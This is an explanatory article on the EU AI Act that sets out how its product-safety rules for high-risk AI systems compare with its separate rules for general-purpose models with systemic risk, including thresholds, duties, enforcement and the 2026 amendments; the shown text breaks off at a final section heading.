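# The EU AI Act: product-safety law combined with systemic-risk rules for general-purpose models

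## How EU product-safety law works and how the AI Act uses it

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers companies that supply AI in the EU, wherever they are based, and most organisations that use AI there in their work. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages, the last in 2028.

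The Act contains two sets of rules. The older and longer set covers AI systems, which are finished products and services such as a program that ranks job applicants. It follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, which governs toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators added the other set during the negotiations to cover general-purpose models, the trained components inside products such as ChatGPT. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note, describes the Act as regulating systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities.

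The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, negotiated changes and adopted it in 2024. In July 2026 they amended it through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. National authorities do most of the checking of AI systems, as they do for other products.

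### From essential requirements to recall: the case of a toy

European product laws used to contain detailed technical specifications, so the law had to change whenever the technology did. *FAQs Support document for the NLF*, a guide from the industry association Orgalim, dates the shift away from this to the mid-1980s, when the "New Approach" kept only essential requirements in legislation and moved the specifications into standards. In 2008 the EU consolidated this method as the New Legislative Framework (NLF). The European Commission describes Decision 768/2008, one of the framework's central acts, as a template from which legislators take common provisions when they write or revise product laws. The decision does not itself regulate any product.

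The 2009 toy-safety directive requires, for instance, that a toy for two-year-olds have no parts that a small child could swallow or inhale, but it gives no dimensions. CEN's *The 'New Approach'* explains that essential requirements like this one set the results to attain or the risks to deal with, and leave the technical solution to the supplier. CEN is one of three private European standards bodies that write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Under the standard for toys, a part is too small if it fits entirely inside a small cylinder of fixed size. Companies need not follow the standard. If a company does, its toy is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. Otherwise, the company has to show by other means that the toy is safe.

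The toy must then undergo conformity assessment before it goes on sale. A toymaker that has followed standards covering all the relevant hazards can do this itself by testing the toy, compiling a technical file and signing a declaration of conformity. If standards are missing or the maker has departed from them, a notified body must examine the toy. Notified bodies are usually private testing firms whose competence a national authority has checked. The law always requires a notified body for lifts.

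The company now puts the letters CE on the toy, which it may then sell in all member states. The mark is the company's own declaration. No public authority has approved the toy, and often nobody outside the company has looked at it. Once products are on sale, national market surveillance authorities take some from the shelves and test them. They can order the maker to correct a fault, withdraw the toy from the shops, or recall the ones that families have already bought. The system is quick and fairly cheap for a careful maker, but an authority may find a fault only after it has hurt someone.

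### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act applies this method to any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. How much of the method applies depends mainly on what people use the system for. The European Commission's public guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, count three, because legal scholars have argued that "limited risk" is not a distinct level. The duties are the same under either count.

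Article 5 bans some practices outright. The Commission counts nine:

- manipulating people to their serious harm
- exploiting vulnerabilities, such as those of children or disabled people
- social scoring
- predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime
- scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- reading emotions at work or in schools
- inferring traits such as religion or political opinion from biometric data
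- live biometric identification by police in public places
- generating child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent

The first eight bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, added by the 2026 amendment, applies from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' guide *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Some bans have exceptions. For example, police may use live facial recognition to look for a kidnapping victim, but except in emergencies they first need permission from a judge or an independent authority. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025), by the law professors Kaminski and Selbst, traces the original list to prominent news stories about the misuse of algorithms.

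Most of the Act's text concerns high-risk systems. A system can enter this category through a product or through its field of use.

The product route starts from Annex I, a list of existing EU product laws. Under Article 6 as amended, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions: it is a product covered by those laws or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body (amended wording reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In a lift, software that decides whether the doors may close on a passenger would be a safety component, but software that learns at which floor the empty cabin should wait would be one only if its failure could endanger someone.

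For toys, lifts and medical devices, which are listed in Section A of the annex, the Act applies in addition to the product law. For aircraft and railways, listed in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and sector law has to include its substantive requirements. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The stated reason, quoted in the commentary *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, was that the machinery rules and the AI Act might overlap. The Commission can now exempt products that stay in Section A from individual requirements of the Act where the product law already gives at least equal protection.

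The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Only the uses named in the annex count, so a chatbot that answers questions about a university's opening hours is not high-risk merely because a university runs it. The Commission can add uses without going back to Parliament and the Council, but only within the eight areas and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed.

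A provider can still take an Annex III system out of the category. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it recognises four situations:

1. The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
3. It detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews the result.
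4. It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider makes this judgement itself, and nobody reviews it in advance. It must document its reasoning before release, register the system and give the documentation to authorities if they ask. Kaminski and Selbst see an incentive for providers to put a human into the process, "authentically or performatively", to escape the requirements. Gasiola and colleagues call the wider danger "risk hacking". Because neither the Act nor the Commission's guidance contains a method for calculating risk, a company assessing its own system can choose a method that puts it in the lower class.

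One clause reduces this worry by making any system that profiles people (roughly, evaluates them from their personal data) high-risk whenever Annex III covers its use. Tools that score job applicants or borrowers usually profile them. The exception will therefore matter mainly for the clerical software used around such decisions, where the dispute will be over whether a "preparatory" output in fact decides the case.

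Below the high-risk category, Article 50 imposes transparency duties. According to the law firm Cobalt's guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, these have applied since 2 August 2026, and a voluntary code covers the marking of AI-generated content. The Commission has issued guidelines on the duties, which aim to help people recognise when they are dealing with AI (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). The duties can also apply to high-risk systems, which is one reason to doubt that "limited risk" is a separate level. All other systems, from spam filters to video games, have almost no obligations. The Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct for them, and their providers and professional users must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff.

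### What a high-risk system has to satisfy

Articles 9 to 15 are the Act's counterpart to the rule about parts a child could swallow. They require the following.

- **Risk management (Article 9).** The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks, reduces them until what remains is acceptable, and keeps doing so for as long as the system is in use. It tests the system before release against measures and thresholds that it has fixed beforehand.
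- **Data (Article 10).** The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The provider checks them for bias and for gaps, with an eye to the place and the people for which it intends the system.
- **Technical documentation (Article 11).** A file, complete before release, must allow an authority to judge whether the system complies.
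- **Record-keeping (Article 12).** The system logs events automatically, so that someone can later trace what happened.
- **Instructions (Article 13).** The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, learns what the system is for, how accurate it is, what can go wrong and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it. When a system identifies someone remotely by face or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.
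- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The system reaches an appropriate level of each, and it resists errors and attacks, including attempts to tamper with its training data.

The open words in this list ("acceptable", "sufficiently", "appropriate") are deliberate. As with the toy, the statute sets the required result and leaves the measurements to harmonised standards. Those standards were late, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for products. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", hard law around a soft interior of technical standards, and they worry about the legitimacy of letting private bodies write those standards.

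Their worry is more serious for AI than for toys. A cylinder can test whether a toy part is too small, but it is much less clear what measurement could determine how much hiring discrimination is an acceptable residual risk. Product law developed to deal with injury, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and fair trial. Kaminski and Selbst argue that a framework that predicts and measures harm suits physical safety better than human rights. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two legal traditions. Gasiola and colleagues are more hopeful. They read the Act as a balancing exercise that considers the severity of a possible harm first and its probability second. They think numbers can help with this balancing, but they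 call the choice of method political.

### Who checks

The provider of a high-risk system must run a quality management system, carry out or obtain the conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking. It must also keep the documentation for ten years and, in most cases, keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties are standard in product law, except for keeping logs. Who performs the assessment depends on why the system is classified as high-risk.

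AI inside a Section A product is assessed under the procedure in that product's law, which involves the same outside body that already examines the lift or medical device. Biometric systems have a rule much like the one for toys. According to Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, a copy of the relevant article, a provider that has applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, may choose between assessing the system internally and having a notified body do it. Without such standards or specifications, it must use a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, as the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* shows.

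For the other seven areas of Annex III, the provider checks its own quality management and technical file against the requirements and, if satisfied, applies the CE marking. A program that rejects job applicants or marks exams can therefore enter the market in every member state before anyone outside the company has examined it.

The Act also regulates systems after release. A provider that has reason to think its system does not conform must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. For software, "recall" includes disabling its use. The provider must also have procedures for reporting serious incidents, such as a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement of fundamental rights law. Member states choose their market surveillance authorities and need not pick the existing product-safety agency. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights can also demand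 the documentation. But Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Act contains no individual right of redress, so a rejected applicant has to rely on other laws, such as those on data protection.

### Purpose, provider and the day of release

This method suits a toy because the toymaker knows what the toy is for, controls its design and finishes it before selling it. The AI Act's high-risk rules are based on the same three assumptions about AI, each of which may be false for a general-purpose model.

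Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends the system, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider has few duties for software intended to summarise documents, but the same software is high-risk if the provider sells it for shortlisting job applicants. The intended purpose also sets the standard for most of Articles 9 to 15, because it determines which people the data should represent and what the system should be accurate at. The provider must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in its risk management, but such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, so it does not by itself make a system high-risk.

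That gives providers a reason to describe their products vaguely. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes it. On this reading, "intended" comes close to "foreseeable", and a general chatbot would be high-risk unless its provider ruled out hiring, credit scoring and other high-risk uses wherever it described the product. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

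The 2026 amendment relies on the provider's intended purpose in one place and looks beyond it in another. For safety components, recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) ties the "safety function" to the purpose that the provider determines, although a component whose failure endangers people still counts. The new ban on sexual imagery depends on what a system can do, although the rules in that part of the Act otherwise depend mostly on what a system is for. The ban applies even to a system that was never meant to produce such images if they are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has not installed adequate safeguards.

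The provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The provider has the heaviest duties because it can act on them. Article 9 covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. A toymaker can enlarge a part that is too small, and the provider of a hiring tool can likewise replace unrepresentative training data if it chose that data.

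Kaminski and Selbst write that these rules assume one actor develops an AI system and another uses it for a particular purpose, an assumption they find breaks down for general-purpose systems. They see a weakness even in the ordinary case, because the provider decides how much human oversight a system needs while the deployer has to supply the people. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. This follows product law, where *2022 Blue Guide the updated EU product rules*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes a similar rule for anyone who changes a product so much that it counts as new.

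"Placing on the market" means first making a system or model available in the EU in the course of business, whether for money or free of charge. The technical file and the conformity assessment must be complete by then. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not cover earlier research, testing and development, except for tests in real-world conditions. After release, the assessment remains valid until someone makes a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Similarly, systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply come under those rules only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

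Unlike a toy, software changes after it leaves the factory, and product law was already struggling with this before the AI Act. The European Commission's main handbook on EU product rules, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), received a new section on software. According to White & Case's *Revised EU “Blue Guide” on product rules zooms in on e-commerce*, it requires manufacturers to have foreseen their software's risks by the time they place the product on the market, and it clarifies which software changes require a new assessment. The Commission has also reviewed the whole framework. According to Global Compliance News' *New Legislative Framework* (2024), one of the review's questions was how well the framework handles products that change after sale through software updates and machine learning. In November 2025, Product Compliance Institute's *Public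 consultation on updating the New Legislative Framework and EU product rules* (2025) reported that the Commission had opened a consultation on revising the framework.

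## The rules for general-purpose models and how they entered the Act

The high-risk rules depend on someone having decided what a product is for. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and the Act covers such models separately in Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56). Legislators settled the content of that chapter only in the last months of the negotiations.

### From the 2021 proposal to the December 2023 deal

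The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. It covered chatbots mainly by requiring that people be told they were talking to a machine. Pre-trained models appeared only in a recital, a paragraph of the preamble, which called on their suppliers to cooperate with the companies that built AI systems. A firm that built a hiring tool on another company's language model would have been responsible for training data it had never seen. Few people noticed the problem at the time. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, less than a year earlier, and hardly anyone outside the field had used a model like it.

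The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online. ChatGPT had opened to the public six days before, too late to influence the text. The Council wanted some of the high-risk requirements to apply to any "general purpose AI system" that might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Commission would first adapt the requirements in an implementing act, which contains detailed rules that it adopts under the control of a committee of member states. A provider could avoid these requirements by excluding, in good faith, every high-risk use in its instructions. This approach stayed within product law because the duties still depended on the product's possible uses and on the uses its provider ruled out. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems apply a similar idea to general chatbots.

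Parliament endorsed its position on 14 June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's public release. It included duties for developers of "foundation models", Parliament's name for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, examine their data for bias, run a quality management system and register each model in an EU database. Makers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Most of these requirements came from product law, but Parliament no longer tied them to use, so they would have applied to a foundation model whatever it was used for.

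Neither position distinguished between models by how capable they were. Support for doing so grew in the autumn of 2023, when negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission discussed light duties for all models and heavier ones for the most powerful. In November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing this approach. They argued that the Act should regulate the application of AI and not the technology as such, since the risk lies in the application. For models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow codes of conduct and publish model cards (short standard descriptions of a model and its limits), with no sanctions at first. National industry was also at stake, as Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, two young companies that hoped to compete with the American laboratories, had warned against strict rules for models.

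The three governments were defending the logic of the original proposal, and their argument is consistent, but it is weak in the case of the hiring tool. A law that regulates only applications puts the duties on the firm that builds the tool, which can neither inspect nor repair the underlying model. Parliament's negotiators refused to leave models to voluntary codes. On 9 December 2023, after three days of talks, the two sides agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for those with systemic risk. The public summary of training data comes from Parliament's text. The codes of practice resemble those in the three governments' paper, but they now help a provider show that it meets legal duties.

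Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July. Smuha's introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* links the late addition of rules for general-purpose models to the rapid spread of generative AI. The sequence of drafts supports this, although the Council's text shows that governments had begun to worry about general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed.

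### Which models the chapter covers

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of systems or applications. The full wording, which SpringLex's *Article 51* reproduces, mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data, in which a model learns by predicting hidden parts of the data, such as the next word. This is only an example, so a model trained in another way can also qualify. The definition applies whether customers use the model over the internet or download it.

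The Act sets no numerical threshold for "significant generality". DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission supplied one in guidelines adopted on 18 July 2025. Under their indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that exceeds this amount but can only transcribe speech or play chess is not general-purpose under the guidelines, which do not bind courts.

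The chapter applies only to models placed on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the definition itself excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, in line with the Act's general exclusion. If a company releases a model only inside its own product, the preamble treats that as placing the model on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules can also apply when a company uses a model for internal processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU.

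A company that merely adapts somebody else's model becomes a provider itself only in exceptional cases.

Intended purpose does not appear anywhere in the definition. A model comes under Chapter V because of what it can do.

### What every model provider must do

The European Commission's online copy of *Article 53*, as amended, lists four duties that apply to every general-purpose model unless it qualifies for the open-source exemption.

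The provider's first duty is to draw up technical documentation, keep it current and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Annex XI sets the minimum content, which includes the model's architecture and number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data and how the provider selected and cleaned it, the computation used, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The provider does not have to send this file to anyone before release, and no outside body has to approve it.

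The provider must also give a second set of documents to companies that want to build systems on the model. These documents must give the companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Legislators included this clause to address the problem of the hiring tool. The minimum list in Annex XII includes the licence, the acceptable uses, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, how the model interacts with outside software, and the type and origin of the training data. It omits test results, which the builder of a high-risk system may need to state how accurate the system is. For those, the builder would have to rely on the more general wording about capabilities and limitations. The provider may also withhold trade secrets.

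The third duty is to have a policy for complying with copyright law. EU law lets companies copy publicly accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved the right to refuse, for example through machine-readable instructions on a website. The provider's policy must in particular cover how it uses state-of-the-art technology to detect and respect these reservations. The Act does not decide whether training on a given work was lawful.

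Finally, the provider publishes a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. This is the only one of the four documents that the public is sure to see. It gives newspapers and photographers' associations some idea of whether a company has used their work.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, but not from the duties on copyright and the training summary. To qualify, the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights (the parameters learned in training) and information on the model's architecture and use. The Commission considers that a licence forbidding commercial use does not qualify. The exemption is reasonable in that anyone can examine an open model directly, but people cannot learn from the weights what data the model was trained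 on or how the provider tested it. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before they release a model, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law marked with the July 2026 changes. The same open-source exemption applies. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and deals with the AI Office. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Product law has long used such representatives so that authorities can reach someone in the EU when the manufacturer is outside it.

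### How a model comes to have systemic risk

"Systemic risk" is a term from financial regulation, where it means the danger that failures spread until they disable a whole system. The Act defines it differently. Article 3(65), quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, describes a risk that meets three conditions:

- It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
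- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, the series of companies between the model's maker and the final user.

Article 3(64), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that was among the best at its release may no longer meet it two years later, even if the model itself has not changed.

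Under the first of two routes in Article 51 of the Act, a model has systemic-risk status if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with appropriate technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. Because such evaluations are hard to standardise, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. This is a hundred times the figure in the guidelines for counting as general-purpose.

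Engineers often estimate the computation needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

A token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training a model with 120 billion parameters on the same data would take about 1.08 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and stated that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

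A company can calculate this number before it starts training, and an authority can check it afterwards without testing the model. But critics such as Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the threshold may miss smaller systems embedded in critical infrastructure. The Commission must change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block.

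The second route is a decision by the Commission that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria for this decision. Several concern the model itself, including its number of parameters, the size or quality of its data, its training computation, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its results in evaluations, such as how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. Others concern how widely the model is used, including its number of registered end-users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Wide adoption can therefore help bring a model with less computation into the category,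 although the model must still meet Article 51's requirement of equivalent capabilities or impact.

#### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under *Article 52*, the provider normally starts the procedure by notifying the European Commission. It must do so without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition of high-impact capabilities or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Because companies plan their computation in advance, a provider may have to notify the Commission before training has finished. If it doesn't, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk once it finds out.

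When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, even though it meets the condition. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model remains classified as having systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision.

The drafting is slightly awkward because computation creates a presumption about a model's capabilities, while the rebuttal clause deals with its risks. A company that used enough computation to trigger the presumption but got a mediocre model would want to argue that the model is not among the most capable. Article 52 does not describe how to do that. The company can probably make the argument in its rebuttal submission, since under the Act's definition a model without high-impact capabilities cannot present systemic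 risk.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

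A model provider that wants to leave the systemic-risk category has to persuade the Commission. This is stricter than the rule for Annex III systems, whose providers can decide for themselves that an exception applies.

### What models with systemic risk add

Article 55 adds four duties to those in Articles 53 and 54.

1. The provider evaluates the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things, and the provider must document it.
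2. It assesses and mitigates possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. The risks may stem from developing the model, from releasing it or from its use.
3. It keeps track of serious incidents and reports relevant information about them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
4. It ensures adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure on which the model depends.

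The technical file must also describe the evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing, the measures taken to adapt or align the model (to make it behave as its developers intend) and the architecture of the surrounding software.

Some of Article 55's requirements resemble those for high-risk systems, which also cover risk management, testing and cybersecurity. But the high-risk requirements concern systems with particular uses, so the maker of an exam-marking program can check how accurately it marks exams, and for which pupils. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its provider has to consider what anyone might do with it in combination with tools and products that may not exist yet. Article 55 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or name particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The Code of Practice supplies much of this detail.

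The duty to report incidents also seems to have been added to the Act late. The Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to a harm such as a death or damage to critical infrastructure, but Article 55 applies the term to models. The definition fits well enough when a chatbot has harmed a user, but less well when someone has stolen a copy of a model's weights and no harm has followed yet.

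Article 56 provides for codes of practice that set out these duties in detail. The AI Office may invite all model providers and the national authorities to help draft a code, and civil society, academics and companies that build on the models may support the work. A code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Its measures for systemic risk must be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability, which is similar to the approach in product-safety law. A provider whose models have no systemic risk can sign up to only the Article 53 part.

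The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for a code of practice. The Commission could have imposed common rules instead if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. The Code of Practice appeared in July. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission, rather than the AI Office, assesses whether a code covers the statutory duties, and it must take the utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. Moving the assessment to the Commission changes less in practice than it seems to, because the AI Office is part of the Commission.

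### The Commission's powers

For models the Act departs from the usual division of labour in product law, in which national authorities inspect and the Commission settles disagreements between them. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce Chapter V, and the Commission must entrust the work to the AI Office. A national market surveillance authority can only ask it to act. The main powers and the channels that feed them are these:

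- *Monitoring (Article 89).* The AI Office may take the steps it needs to check whether providers comply with the Act and keep to approved codes. Companies that build systems on a model can complain about its provider. They have had a dedicated channel since 31 July 2026, the date of the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).
- *Alerts (Article 90).* The scientific panel can warn the AI Office that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. The Commission may then use its other powers to look into the matter.
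- *Information (Article 91).* The Commission may request the provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
- *Evaluation (Article 92).* The AI Office may test a model, after consulting the AI Board, if the documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or in order to investigate systemic risks. It can have independent experts do the work. The Commission may demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.
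- *Measures (Article 93).* The Commission may request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, or that it reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before any of the last three steps. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during the dialogue to mitigate that risk, the Commission can make the commitment binding and close the matter. Article 94 gives providers the same procedural rights that companies have under the EU's market surveillance regulation, adapted to their case.

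A provider that refuses a "request" under Articles 91 to 93 risks a fine. *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The four grounds for a fine are breaking the relevant rules, withholding information or supplying it in incorrect or misleading form, ignoring a requested measure, and denying access for an evaluation.

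To fine a model provider under Article 101, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Under the parallel provision for AI systems, intent and negligence are factors to weigh when setting a fine. Article 101 is harsher on small companies, however, because it doesn't limit their fines to the lower of the two maximum amounts, as the rules for systems do. Before deciding, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider. It must also take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

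Withdrawal and recall come directly from product law, and they suit some models better than others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. If the company has published the weights, it can stop distributing them but cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

### When the rules apply

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025. The powers in Articles 88 to 94 and the fines in Article 101 followed on 2 August 2026, so for a year providers had legal duties that the European Commission could not yet enforce. The Commission says that during that year the AI Office received information from providers and held technical dialogues with them.

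Under Article 111(3), providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This longer deadline matters less as companies replace those models with new ones, which must comply from release.

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules but kept the dates for the rules on general-purpose models. As a result, the general-purpose rules, which legislators added last, became enforceable sixteen months before the first high-risk requirements are due to apply.

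### The two sets of rules side by side

The Act requires conformity assessment and CE marking for high-risk AI systems, but not for general-purpose models. No notified body examines a model before release, and the provider does not sign a declaration of conformity.

The rules for general-purpose models still use terms from product law. Articles 40 and 41, in the chapter on high-risk systems, cover harmonised standards and the common specifications that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. Both articles also apply to general-purpose models, and a model that follows such a document is presumed to meet the duties the document covers. Articles 53 and 55 repeat this presumption for harmonised standards. They let providers rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists, and they require a provider that follows neither to show the Commission "alternative adequate means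 of compliance". The Act provides no procedure for certifying that a model conforms, so in practice the presumption matters when the Commission checks compliance.

As amended in 2026, Article 75 also makes the AI Office the exclusive supervisor of many AI systems: those whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first group has exceptions, including systems related to regulated products and those for critical infrastructure. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can impose daily penalties to make a company obey. Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, mentions such penalties in passing but authorises only fines, so the AI Office appears unable to impose daily penalties over the models themselves.

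| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A finished product or service, or a safety component of one | A trained model that others can build into many systems |
| Trigger | Intended purpose: a listed sensitive use, or a role in a regulated product that needs outside assessment | Generality; for the added duties, high-impact capabilities (presumed above 10^25 operations) or designation by the Commission |
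| Proof | Conformity assessment before release, by the provider or a notified body; declaration of conformity and CE marking | Documentation; a code of practice, a harmonised standard once one exists, or other adequate means |
| Supervisor | National market surveillance authorities; the AI Office for many systems built on the same company's model or part of very large platforms | The Commission, through the AI Office |
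| Sanction | Correction, withdrawal or recall; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower) | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

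## Three views on whether the two sets of rules fit together

Legal scholars disagree about whether the Act needed rules for models, and whether the rules it has belong with the rest of the law. One view is that the Act is a single system with two layers, because some risks come from how a product is used and others from a model that has no fixed use. Another is that model rules don't belong in a law about products. A third is that the Act should have rules on systemic risk, but that its current ones are too narrow. These views do not divide scholars into separate camps. For example, Fabian Teichmann defends the two layers partly by drawing on earlier work by Philipp Hacker, a leading critic of the Act's definition of systemic risk.

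### One law with two layers

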